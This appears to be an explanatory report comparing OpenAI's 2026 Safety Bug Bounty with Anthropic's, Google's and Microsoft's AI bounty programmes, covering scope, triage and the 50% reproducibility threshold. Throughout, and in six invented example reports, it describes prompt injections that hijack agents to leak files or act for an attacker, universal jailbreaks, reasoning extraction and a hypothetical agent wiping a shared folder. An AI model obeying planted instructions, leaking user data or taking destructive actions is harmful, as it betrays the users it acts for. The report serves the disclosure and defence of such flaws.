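# OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty compared with other AI companies' safety and jailbreak bounties

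## What a bug bounty is and why AI models fit it badly

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products under published rules. Software companies have long run them, mostly for security flaws. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of ways people can abuse its products or the products can cause harm. OpenAI (2026) said it would accept such reports "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The new programme runs alongside OpenAI's older security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

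OpenAI's public programme does not pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its safeguards should block and are the best-known way of making an AI model misbehave. OpenAI pays for certain jailbreaks in separate private bounties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has paid for jailbreaks since 2024. Google, like OpenAI, excludes them from its public AI programme. The differences between OpenAI's offer and its competitors' therefore depend largely on which harms each company thinks a bounty can handle, which in turn depends on how bounties work.

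### How a bounty runs

The company first publishes rules of conduct and a scope, which lists the products and kinds of finding it will consider. The rules usually include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's ordinary security bounty are typical. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research. Researchers must stay out of other people's accounts, exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it, and say nothing in public until Anthropic gives written permission.

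Suppose a researcher discovers that a website's password-reset link works for any account, not just the account of the person who requested it. The researcher opens two accounts, uses one to take over the other, writes down every step and sends in a report. The report often goes to Bugcrowd or HackerOne, two companies that run bounties for other organizations. They supply the reporting system, access to a large pool of researchers and, if the client wants it, staff to read each report first.

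That first reading is triage, the sorting of incoming reports by validity, severity and the team responsible. Under Bugcrowd's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023), an analyst checks that the report is in scope and describes a real vulnerability, looks for earlier reports of the same flaw, and then repeats the researcher's steps. If the steps work, the analyst assigns a priority from P1, the most urgent, down to P5. The public Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy gives a baseline rating for each common kind of flaw. The company that owns the product then decides whether to accept the report, approves the payment and fixes the flaw. Bugcrowd's engineers can retest the product on request.

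Bugcrowd aims to finish triaging P1 reports within two business days and less urgent ones within seven. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* lists two to four business days for triage, four to ten more days for the client's review, and payment about two weeks after submission. Severity largely determines the reward. Among duplicate reports, Anthropic pays only for the first that its staff can fully reproduce, and it pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

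A bug bounty depends on submissions being easy to check. OpenAI launched its security bounty on April 11, 2023, with rewards that rose with severity and impact (OpenAI, 2023). A day later, Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that 14 vulnerabilities had already been identified and that staff were confirming or rejecting submissions within two hours on average. That speed is plausible for flaws like the reset link, because staff can test whether it opens a stranger's account.

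Even ordinary bug bounties become hard to run when reports take a lot of work to check. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its programme into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic requires a working proof of concept with every submission and reserves the right to close theoretical or mistaken reports that come from automated scanners or AI.

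### The terms for AI flaws

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. The faulty reset link is one because it exposes a stranger's account. A safety issue is a way a product can cause or assist harm, and it need not involve a security vulnerability. For example, OpenAI's list includes an OpenAI product carrying out a forbidden action on OpenAI's website at scale.

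Such products are agents, which take actions for a user, such as browsing, sending mail or running code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent works through a remote browser, runs code and can access a user's Google Drive. Agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which a third party plants text, for example on a web page, that makes a user's agent follow the attacker's instructions. In an example from *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, an article on the German technology site heise, an attacker manipulates a Google Calendar entry to open the victim's smart shutters and switch the lights on or off.

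In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and there may be no victim in the conversation. Researchers had found jailbreaks that made ChatGPT write malicious code before OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, as TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* noted. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. In practice, companies define the class by a fixed list of test questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the bounty's biology and chemistry questions.

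Jailbreakers now often have to get past safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. For example, Anthropic designed the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block requests for ransomware but allow ordinary debugging. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Anthropic paid for red-teaming in 2024, when it invited outsiders to try to get around a safety system it had not yet released.

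### Where model behaviour differs from a software bug

Researchers disagree about whether AI flaws need their own rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies, treats the question as open. There is a good argument that many of these flaws don't need them. If an attacker tricks a model into running code on the company's servers, that is an ordinary security vulnerability, even though the attack went through the model. The argument is harder to make when the model's output is itself the harm.

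HackerOne and Anthropic both make reproducibility a condition of payment. An ordinary software bug, such as a password reset link that opens a stranger's account, will usually keep working until someone fixes it. But a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that draws out forbidden instructions on one attempt may be refused on the next. Someone therefore has to decide how often an attack on a model must work to qualify. OpenAI's threshold for prompt injection is half of all attempts.

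Any such threshold can reject an attack that meets it. If a triager runs an attack ten times and requires at least five successes, an attack that works half the time will fail about 38% of such tests by chance, assuming each attempt is independent. An attack that works one time in ten will nearly always fail the test, yet a user who tries it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success. The threshold keeps triage manageable, but it is a poor guide to danger when users can retry freely.

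Harmful answers are also harder to fix. A programmer can fix the reset flaw by adding a missing check, and the report closes once someone has tested the link again. A harmful answer arises from the model's training as a whole, so there is no comparable line of code to fix. OpenAI gave this as its reason for excluding the content of prompts and responses in 2023. Its Bugcrowd page, quoted by TechTarget, said that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research.

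A developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or tightening its classifiers, but tighter classifiers also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests to Fable 5 so that it can catch dangerous ones more reliably. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider than on earlier models. Anthropic also acknowledges that some jailbreaks may exploit a fundamental capability of the model and take a long time to patch.

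Without a patch, it is also harder to tell which reports are duplicates. Two reports of the reset flaw count as one bug because one repair resolves both. When two people get the same forbidden answer with different wordings, they may have found one weakness or two, and perhaps nobody can tell until a change to the model stops one prompt but not the other. Duplicates can be unclear in conventional software too. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic warned that it was reworking how Claude Code, its coding agent, asks permission to run commands. It would still accept reports of ways around the permission step, but would probably close them as duplicates if the rework was going to fix them.

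Harm is also harder to judge in an AI model's answer than in a conventional security bug. A triager can call unauthorized access to an account a breach without knowing the intruder's motive, but whether an answer is harmful depends on who is asking and what they could have found elsewhere. For example, security professionals hired to break into a company's systems need much the same exploit code as criminals do.

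Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool or model could have found it then. The same finding from a present-day model rates zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale because every scanner now detects the flaw. OpenAI applies a rougher version of this test by refusing to pay for jailbreaks that return information anyone can easily find with a search engine.

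This contrast is a matter of degree. Bugcrowd acknowledges that before its taxonomy existed, every client defined a "critical" bug differently, and even now the taxonomy's rating is only a starting point. Security researchers more or less reached a shared scale by arguing over many similar bugs. Anthropic says no agreed framework exists for jailbreaks.

Google drew the firmest conclusion from these difficulties. When it set up its dedicated AI programme, it told researchers that a reward programme was not the "right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It asked them to use the feedback buttons in its products instead. Despite the new programme's name, OpenAI's position in 2026 is still close to its position in 2023. For a flaw outside its listed categories, it requires a direct path to user harm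 and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that reflects its earlier objection to model safety reports.

The private biology bounties handle the problem differently, with a fixed list of ten questions, so the triager can count how many were answered. Somebody still has to judge whether each answer is good enough to matter, and the result covers only the subjects on the list.

Paying people to report bad model behaviour that isn't a security flaw is older than any of these programmes. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, traces the practice to bounties for bias, including one Twitter ran in 2021 on its image-cropping algorithm. The paper criticises current programmes because some admit researchers only by invitation and many leave out bias, unfairness and misinformation. The 2025 study of vendors' policies found that vendors and academics mostly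 deal with technical vulnerabilities, while most publicly recorded AI incidents concern the content that models produce. It also found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind.

### The main programmes by date

- April 11, 2023: OpenAI's security bounty, on Bugcrowd, for conventional vulnerabilities; OpenAI raised the rewards in late 2026, as Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported.
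- August 2024: Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, by invitation through HackerOne, for universal jailbreaks, which it announced in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*.
- July 17, 2025: the first of OpenAI's biology bounties, for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent; a year later OpenAI (2026) made them an ongoing private programme.
- October 6, 2025: Google's AI programme, for security and abuse flaws in its AI products, which had been part of a broader abuse programme, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.
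- March 25, 2026: OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, on Bugcrowd, for abuse and safety risks that need not involve a security vulnerability.
- July 2026: Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak programme, on HackerOne, for jailbreaks that get forbidden hacking help out of Claude Fable 5.

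## What OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts and rejects

The Safety Bug Bounty covers harm done through agents, exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, and weaknesses in what OpenAI calls account and platform integrity. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks but may reward other flaws case by case. The programme runs on Bugcrowd under the same rules as the company's security bounty, with several additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

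OpenAI is mainly interested in products that act for a user or can read whatever the user can read. SecurityWeek names the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, the web-browsing agent Operator and Connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email and file storage. Other ChatGPT tools are also covered. OpenAI's announcement refers to its browser, ChatGPT agent and "similar agentic products", a phrase broad enough to include agents released after March.

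### Harm done through agents

The most detailed clause covers prompt injection and data exfiltration, which means sending data where an attacker can read it. A researcher has to show that an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, even if no user is harmed. OpenAI gives no example, but presumably an agent that opens thousands of ChatGPT accounts on command would qualify and one that clicked a forbidden button once would not.

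For any other harmful action by an agent, the researcher must show "plausible and material harm". The harm need not have happened yet, but the researcher must give a believable account of how it would happen, and it must be significant. A coding agent that wipes a shared folder when asked to tidy up seems to meet both conditions. OpenAI's wording here doesn't require an attacker, but SecurityWeek describes the programme as looking for abuse risks, so a pure accident is probably a weaker candidate than a failure that an outsider can trigger deliberately.

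Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. According to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, OpenAI wants reports of MCP flaws that let someone trick, misconfigure or bypass these connections and so cause real harm, for example by reading data without permission or acting under another person's account.

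OpenAI adds that anyone testing MCP must follow the terms of service of any third parties, probably because its safe harbour can't bind other companies. OpenAI can promise not to sue over tests of its own systems, but it can't make that promise for, say, a mail provider. Researchers can avoid most of the difficulty by running their own MCP server and filling it with decoy data. Flaws that appear only with a particular commercial service are harder to test, because the provider may forbid testing altogether.

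### OpenAI's secrets and account controls

OpenAI will pay for model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning. Its reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and OpenAI keeps most of that text from users. It doesn't explain why it pays for these reports, but competitors could use the hidden text to train their own models. Training a model on another model's output is called distillation, and written-out reasoning is good material for it. OpenAI has reason to worry about this, as its *Security* news page lists a September 30, 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

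This clause makes an exception to the exclusion of jailbreaks when the output reveals OpenAI's own secrets. A prompt that gets a model to print its hidden reasoning fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, since it produces output that OpenAI's safeguards are meant to withhold, but OpenAI accepts it.

A separate line covers vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information. OpenAI gives no examples there either, and many such flaws would also be ordinary security vulnerabilities.

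The account and platform integrity category covers the systems OpenAI uses to decide which accounts to trust and to block automated ones. Its examples are getting past anti-automation controls, manipulating the signals that make an account look trustworthy, and evading restrictions, suspensions or bans. Quinn adds flaws that let one person create accounts in bulk or bypass rate limits, which cap how often an account can use a service.

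### Which programme takes a report

In its announcement, OpenAI directs reports of flaws that let users reach features, data or functions beyond their permissions to its security bounty. Quinn lists such flaws among the findings that the Safety programme rewards, but OpenAI's announcement is the better authority.

For example, a free user who finds a way to switch on paid features has broken an access control, which is a security vulnerability. A banned user who comes back under a new name may not have broken any access control, because each step of the sign-up is open to any new customer. The problem in that case is that OpenAI's systems failed to recognize the banned user.

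Many reports will fall on the boundary between safety and security. If instructions injected into a web page make an agent leak a private file, OpenAI lists the problem under safety, although it is arguably also a security vulnerability because it exposes the user's data. Staff from both bounty teams triage submissions and can move a report between programmes, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem, so a report sent to the wrong programme should still be considered. The choice can still affect the reward, because the Safety programme's maximum of $7,500 is far below that of the security bounty.

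### Jailbreaks and the case-by-case clause

OpenAI puts jailbreaks out of scope. It separately excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine. On its own, the second exclusion would allow reports of a bypass that did serious damage. Because the first exclusion has no impact condition, however, such a bypass seems to qualify only if the flaw also fits one of the listed categories or the case-by-case clause.

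In 2023, OpenAI's bug bounty excluded reports about prompts and responses unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope, TechTarget reported. Model safety issues had to go through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Since March 2026, OpenAI can reward reports of safety problems that don't compromise security, but mostly those involving agents and its own systems.

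The case-by-case clause is the only general provision for flaws outside the three groups. Under it, OpenAI may consider a report if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and has a discrete fix. For example, a parent might turn on a content restriction in the ChatGPT app, only for the setting to silently fail to carry over when the child opens the website. That flaw would be a good candidate because the harm follows directly from the failure and an engineer can fix it by making the website read the setting.

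Product design flaws will meet these conditions more easily than model flaws. An outsider can recommend that an agent ask permission before it sends a file. But outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained the model, and a recommendation to train it better isn't a discrete step. The same preference affects rewards within the listed categories. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward goes to severe, consistently reproducible issues that come with clear recommended steps or mitigations.

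### Six reports under the rules

Six invented reports show where the boundaries lie. OpenAI keeps discretion over rewards, so the outcomes below are the likeliest readings of its rules.

The central case OpenAI describes is one where third-party text hijacks an agent and leaks private data. For example, a researcher might plant hidden instructions on a web page and ask an agent, running on a test account, to summarize the page. Suppose that in 7 of 10 tries, the agent opens a file in the account's connected storage and sends the contents to an address the researcher controls. The attack works more than half the time, and triagers should be able to confirm it without much trouble. If the true success rate is 70%, the attack will succeed at least five times in ten new tries about 95% of the time.

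Suppose the same page works in only 3 of 10 tries. The report fails the 50% condition, even though the leaked file is just as private. The researcher can't easily submit it under another clause, because prompt injection is already listed. The "plausible and material harm" clause covers only actions OpenAI hasn't listed, and the case-by-case clause covers only flaws outside the listed categories. The practical option is to improve the attack until it succeeds more often, or to find out what the three successful tries had in common.

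A prompt that makes ChatGPT swear is out. OpenAI uses rude language as an example of what it won't reward.

The Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of ways to evade an account ban, because OpenAI lists ban evasion as in scope. The researcher would need to show a weakness in OpenAI's controls, such as a trust signal that anyone can fake. If the method involves taking over another customer's account, the report should go to the security bounty instead. Demonstrating the flaw also requires a banned account, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how to get one in good faith.

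The prompt that yields dangerous biology may well be the most serious of the six, but the public programme doesn't accept it because it is a jailbreak. The case-by-case clause doesn't help much either, because the likely victims are people other than the user and there is no discrete fix. The finding belongs in OpenAI's private biology bounty, which takes vetted applicants. The full prize in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. A lesser result could earn a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

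The last report concerns a person in a mental health crisis who asks ChatGPT for help and gets a reply that makes things worse. It involves no attack, agent action, leaked company secret or failed account control, so it could qualify only under the case-by-case clause. The path to user harm is very direct, but the reply came from the model's training, so the report will usually fail the condition that the problem have a discrete fix.

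The report might be accepted if the researcher can trace the failure to a particular part of the product. For example, a message with a helpline number might fail to appear when the user writes in Portuguese, which an engineer could fix. Otherwise the report concerns a content issue, and *FLARE-AI* describes how AI bounties commonly exclude these and companies direct people to other channels. Those channels may well lead to an improvement, but a researcher who spends weeks documenting such replies can't count on being paid.

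### What the 50% threshold does

The threshold excludes attacks that would do a lot of damage in practice, such as the injection that worked in 3 of 10 tries. If an attack has a true success rate of 30% and an attacker tries it on five targets, the chance that all five escape is 0.7^5, or about 17%, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker therefore gets at least one victim about 83% of the time. On a web page that a thousand agents visit, the same attack would hijack about 300 of them.

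Ten attempts also give a poor estimate of the success rate. OpenAI doesn't state a number of attempts in its announcement. If a triager makes ten and requires five successes, the 30% attack, which should fail, would pass about 15% of the time. The researcher with 3 successes out of 10 may have an eligible attack and not know it, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

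Researchers can also choose which results to send. Someone who runs the 30% attack in ten batches of ten has about an 80% chance of getting at least one batch with five or more successes, and could submit only that batch without inventing anything. Triagers therefore have good reason to rely on their own runs and give the submitted figure little weight.

Longer tests would reduce these errors. An attack with a true success rate of 60% fails a ten-try test about 17% of the time, but it fails a hundred-try test that requires fifty successes only about 2% of the time. The 30% attack would practically never pass the longer test. An attack with a true rate of exactly 50% would still pass about half the time however many tries the triager runs, as with any sharp cut-off.

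All of this assumes that each attempt has the same odds, but real attacks may depend on the user's settings. Suppose an injection always works on people who have connected their email and never works on anyone else. If three users in ten have connected it, the overall success rate is 30%, but a triager with email connected will see the attack succeed every time. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 50% applies to all users or only under the conditions a report sets out. Researchers normally state the conditions in ordinary bug reports, so it makes sense to do the same here.

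There is a strong case for a threshold. Staff need to see an attack work before they can study it, and they may have to sort through large numbers of AI-generated reports like those Hale described at GitHub. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI says it values reliability in its security bounty because a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker can exploit it and understand its impact.

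Repeatability also matters when engineers test a repair. If an attack used to work half the time and now fails ten times in a row, luck is an unlikely explanation, because an unrepaired flaw would produce that result only about once in a thousand sets of ten attempts. If the attack worked only 5% of the time, ten straight failures would happen about 60% of the time without a repair, so the engineers would learn almost nothing from them.

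But these arguments don't require a threshold as high as 50%. An attack with a 30% success rate will succeed at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time. Ten straight failures after a repair would be fairly good evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired flaw would produce them only about 3% of the time. For data theft, one success can be enough to prove that the flaw is real. If a researcher puts a long random string in a decoy file and that string turns up on the researcher's server, it almost certainly didn't get there by coincidence.

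OpenAI could also make longer tests less work. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, in an effort called Defense Factory. The same tools seem suited to running an injection a hundred times.

A single result is much less convincing when the evidence is the model's own text. In *URGENT* (2026), Uzonyi, an independent researcher, describes using ChatGPT normally and getting a response that contained what looked like another person's medical information. Uzonyi reported it to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, but there was no way to tell from the outside whether ChatGPT had leaked a real record or made one up. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact.

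OpenAI later reopened the report after an internal review validated an underlying technical issue that occurred only in narrow conditions. The company fixed the issue, rated the report P1, the most urgent level, and paid $2,000. It did not confirm that the information was authentic or belonged to another user, although Uzonyi's account treats it as a real leak. This is a single case, told mostly by the person whose report was first rejected, and OpenAI handled it as a security problem rather than under the 50% rule. Still, it shows how requiring repeatability can delay fixing a flaw that OpenAI itself later considered critical. Uzonyi suggests that someone with access to internal logs should check reports of leaked personal data before anyone closes them as not reproducible. That seems right, because outsiders cannot do this check themselves.

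The threshold also applies regardless of severity. An injection that leaks tax records in 3 of 10 tries fails it, while one that adds a junk calendar entry in 9 of 10 meets it, though the second would still have to count as harmful. OpenAI could keep the 50% rule for minor harms and accept a lower rate for serious ones. It would then have somewhat more reports to review, but the extra reports would be worth reading.

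### Whom the rules protect

Apart from the case-by-case clause, OpenAI lists six kinds of finding it will accept. Prompt injection and other harmful actions by agents mainly threaten users and the people they deal with. Forbidden actions on OpenAI's website, leaks of model reasoning and leaks of other proprietary information mainly threaten OpenAI. Weak account controls threaten both, because a company that can't enforce its bans loses money to automated abuse and leaves its customers and the public exposed to scammers and spammers who return.

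By this count, about half of the list mainly protects the company. The count is a poor guide to how the programme works in practice, because the two clauses on agents are broad and could easily bring in most of the reports. The conditions attached to each clause are more informative. A researcher who reports harm to users must show that an injection works half the time, or that the harm is plausible and material, or that there is a direct path to harm and a discrete fix. OpenAI's announcement sets no such condition for leaked reasoning, so the researcher only has to get the model to reveal it.

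In effect, OpenAI asks for less proof when the loss is its own. The reason may be innocent, since the leak of a secret is itself the damage and triagers don't need a further argument about consequences. Security bounties treat exposed customer data the same way.

OpenAI isn't unusual in this. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a 2025 study of AI vendors' policies, found that 90% of policies put model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) in scope, compared with 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful output and 27% for jailbreaks. Each percentage counts only the policies whose position on that issue researchers could classify. Companies are most willing to pay for flaws that look like theft or unauthorized access, whether the property at risk belongs to them or to their customers.

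### Changes since March 2026

OpenAI's announcement still has its original wording, and the bounty changes it has publicized since then concern its other programmes. In November 2026 it raised the rewards in its security bounty. Measured at the middle of each severity level's range, rewards for flaws rated medium to critical rose more than fourfold on average, Pogorelec reports, and OpenAI added bonuses for high-quality reports, a loyalty scheme and short campaigns for testing new features. Pogorelec doesn't mention the Safety programme in that report.

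A company can edit its Bugcrowd page at any time, so smaller revisions can happen without an announcement. The 2025 study tracked 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI, using archived pages and the platforms' change logs, and counted 205 changes. Anyone preparing a report should therefore read the current Bugcrowd rules first.

The November increase affects the Safety programme indirectly, because researchers now lose more money if a report goes to the lower-paying bounty. A researcher with an injection that leaks private data therefore has a stronger reason to present it as a security vulnerability, but OpenAI's triagers decide which programme it goes to.

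## How other companies treat harms that are not security flaws

Google and Microsoft, like OpenAI, pay when an attacker turns an AI product against another person. Their standing programmes pay nothing when the product simply gives a bad answer. Google asks people to report bad answers through the feedback buttons in its products, while Microsoft accepts these reports through the same portal as security reports and investigates some of them.

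### What Google accepts

Google already paid for reports of some harms that aren't security flaws before it extended the offer to AI products in 2023. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. One of Google's examples is a social app that shows people which of their contacts have accounts. The feature works as designed, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use it to build a large database of users. Google wants reports of methods of abuse rather than single cases, so a way to shift a Google Maps rating with fake reviews that its systems miss would qualify, but a report that one business has fake reviews would not.

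In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws out of the abuse scheme and into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Two Google engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new program covers flaws in which interaction with a generative model is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

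According to SecurityWeek, Google pays the most for attacks that change a victim's account or data, followed by attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. It also pays for attacks that extract a model's parameters, switch on server-side features without authorization, cause a lasting denial of service, or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. The last category presumably includes planting an instruction in an assistant's saved memory, where it would affect every later conversation.

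Press reports disagree about whether Google's bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine say it is out of scope, while heise says injections qualify if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account. These reports are compatible if Google pays for the effect of an injection and not for the technique. For example, if hidden text in an email makes Gemini, Google's assistant, delete the recipient's calendar, that should qualify because the victim has lost data. If the text only makes Gemini summarize the email in rhyme, it shows that injection is possible but doesn't produce a result that Google pays for. Google made the same distinction in its older abuse rules, which covered injections that changed a victim's account or fed into decisions directly affecting victims.

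Those older rules excluded forbidden, misleading or false content that people generate in their own sessions. This ruled out both jailbreaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. According to TechRadar, Google kept the content exclusion in the new programme and also excluded alignment issues, a loose term for a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend. Biased answers presumably fall under the content exclusion too.

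### What Microsoft accepts

Microsoft's standing AI bounty, the *Copilot Bounty Program*, covers the personal-account version of its Copilot assistant on the web, in Windows and the Edge browser, on phones, and in WhatsApp and Telegram. It requires reports to show a security impact of at least moderate severity and a flaw that can be reproduced on the latest version of the product.

Microsoft publishes its severity scale, which depends heavily on what the victim has to do. A prompt injection is critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user clicking anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops one level to important. An injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker typically earns nothing.

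Microsoft also rates attacks that infer secrets from a model's answers, based on how confidential the secret is. It would consider getting Copilot to reveal part of another user's confidential input an important flaw, but it doesn't count revealing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability. Google's older rules covered system prompts only when they contained sensitive information.

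Microsoft's Copilot bounty doesn't normally pay for cases where the model only pretends to run code. For example, a researcher might ask the assistant to run a command on its server and get back a convincing list of files. That looks like a serious break-in, but the model may have invented the list. Microsoft also usually declines to pay for kinds of flaw for which it is already investigating a broad defence, so a researcher can find a real injection and earn nothing.

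Microsoft ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, from February 17 to March 18, 2026. Only participants in a live hacking event were eligible. Microsoft excluded content that was "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive" and flaws in agents that users had built insecurely.

Microsoft treats harmful content much more systematically than Google does, although it doesn't pay for reports of it. Researchers file reports in the security portal and select "AI derived harm" as the impact. Microsoft lists eleven categories of content problem, including self-harm, hate speech, election misinformation, unfair treatment of demographic groups, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It decides whether each problem is in scope for investigation but doesn't assign a severity. It considers how detailed the model's response was, whether the information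 was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the product.

Jailbreaks have no category of their own and are classified by the content they produce. For example, a jailbreak that got Copilot to give instructions for a nerve agent would come under the weapons category, provided the information wasn't readily available to the public.

Unintentional errors don't fit Microsoft's list well. Its category for false information covers content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", but Copilot could give somebody the wrong dose of a medicine without anyone intending to deceive. Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive, so it could still investigate, but its rules cover ordinary false statements less clearly than they cover slurs.

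Microsoft's portal doesn't accept reports of child sexual abuse material. The company directs those reports to the reporting features in its products or to a separate form called Report a Concern.

Researchers who don't receive a bounty can still get public credit if their report leads to a fix. An early version of Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page for AI safety listed one person, in an entry dated January 31, 2025. The category was probably new then, so the count is weak evidence of how often Microsoft gives this credit.

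Microsoft also tells researchers who test Copilot to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. If Microsoft applied that instruction to a jailbreak that worked because of the underlying model, it would send the researcher to a company whose public programme doesn't accept jailbreaks.

### Why Google and Microsoft leave content out

Google's main reason for using feedback buttons is that they record details its safety teams need to work out why the model misbehaved, such as the user's context and the model version (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). Kotsovinos and Flynn describe the remedy as long-term safety training across the whole model, so a report is useful as one piece of evidence among many.

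This is a good reason to collect the details, but it doesn't determine whether Google should pay for reports. Microsoft gets the same kind of record for its bounty by asking researchers to type "/id" in the chat and copy the conversation's identifier into the report. For the Microsoft 365 event, it also asked them to press the thumbs-down button, so it received each finding through both the bounty and the product's feedback system. Google could ask for both and pay for the reports it found most useful.

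Microsoft explains less. It says its bounties aim to find technical vulnerabilities with a direct and demonstrable impact on customers' security, which rules out most content issues by definition. It calls the assessment of content "an emerging space" and says that submissions help it develop its standards. That suggests Microsoft doesn't yet trust its own measure of how bad an answer is, which it would need in order to pay bounties by severity.

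Both companies treat harmful content as their own problem. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper on Microsoft's AI red team, sorts the effects of attacks into security and safety, with hate speech, self-harm and child abuse content under safety. Microsoft's own staff test for both, but its Copilot bounty pays outsiders only for security findings.

### The argument for excluding jailbreaks

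The companies' rules and statements suggest, roughly, that jailbreaks are plentiful, most do little harm, and one report seldom leads to one fix, so a public offer to pay for them would overwhelm the staff who triage reports. Neither company sets out this argument in full.

Jailbreaks are plentiful because people can look for them without technical skill. Finding a flaw in a password system takes some, but a jailbreak may take only a made-up story about a dying grandmother. Each success also has many variants, since a prompt that works as a story may also work as a poem or in another language. Jailbreaks are most plentiful for rules that companies enforce lightly, such as those against swearing. On subjects where companies use strict safety classifiers, working jailbreaks are scarce enough that OpenAI and Anthropic offer prizes for them.

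It is also true that most jailbreaks do little harm. Many produce insults, or facts that are easy to find online. When it first published reward criteria for AI, Google (2023) excluded harmful results that people could already get with other tools, and OpenAI and Microsoft apply similar tests. But low average harm is a poor reason to exclude the worst cases. Most reports to ordinary bug bounties are minor too, and companies deal with that by paying little or nothing for minor flaws and a lot for critical ones. Microsoft's weapons category already has a basic severity threshold, because its criteria include whether the information is readily available to the public.

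Google's own abuse programme weakens the argument, although the lack of a discrete fix is a real difficulty. Google says that abuse risks, unlike security vulnerabilities, are often inherent to a product's features, so the right response is often to add protections against large-scale misuse and leave the feature running. It still pays for reports of problems that it can reduce but not remove. It also warns that these reports can take longer to assess, because staff have to study how a real attacker would behave and what they would gain. Contact lookups are easier to handle than jailbreaks because an engineer can set a limit and count how many lookups get through, but the difference is one of degree.

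The strongest part of the argument is the staff time that triage would take. If a chatbot had 100 million weekly users and one in 10,000 sent in a jailbreak each week in the hope of a reward, the company would get 10,000 reports a week. At 15 minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours to read, which is full-time work for about 62 people. Most of those people would spend their time explaining why trivial jailbreaks didn't qualify for a reward.

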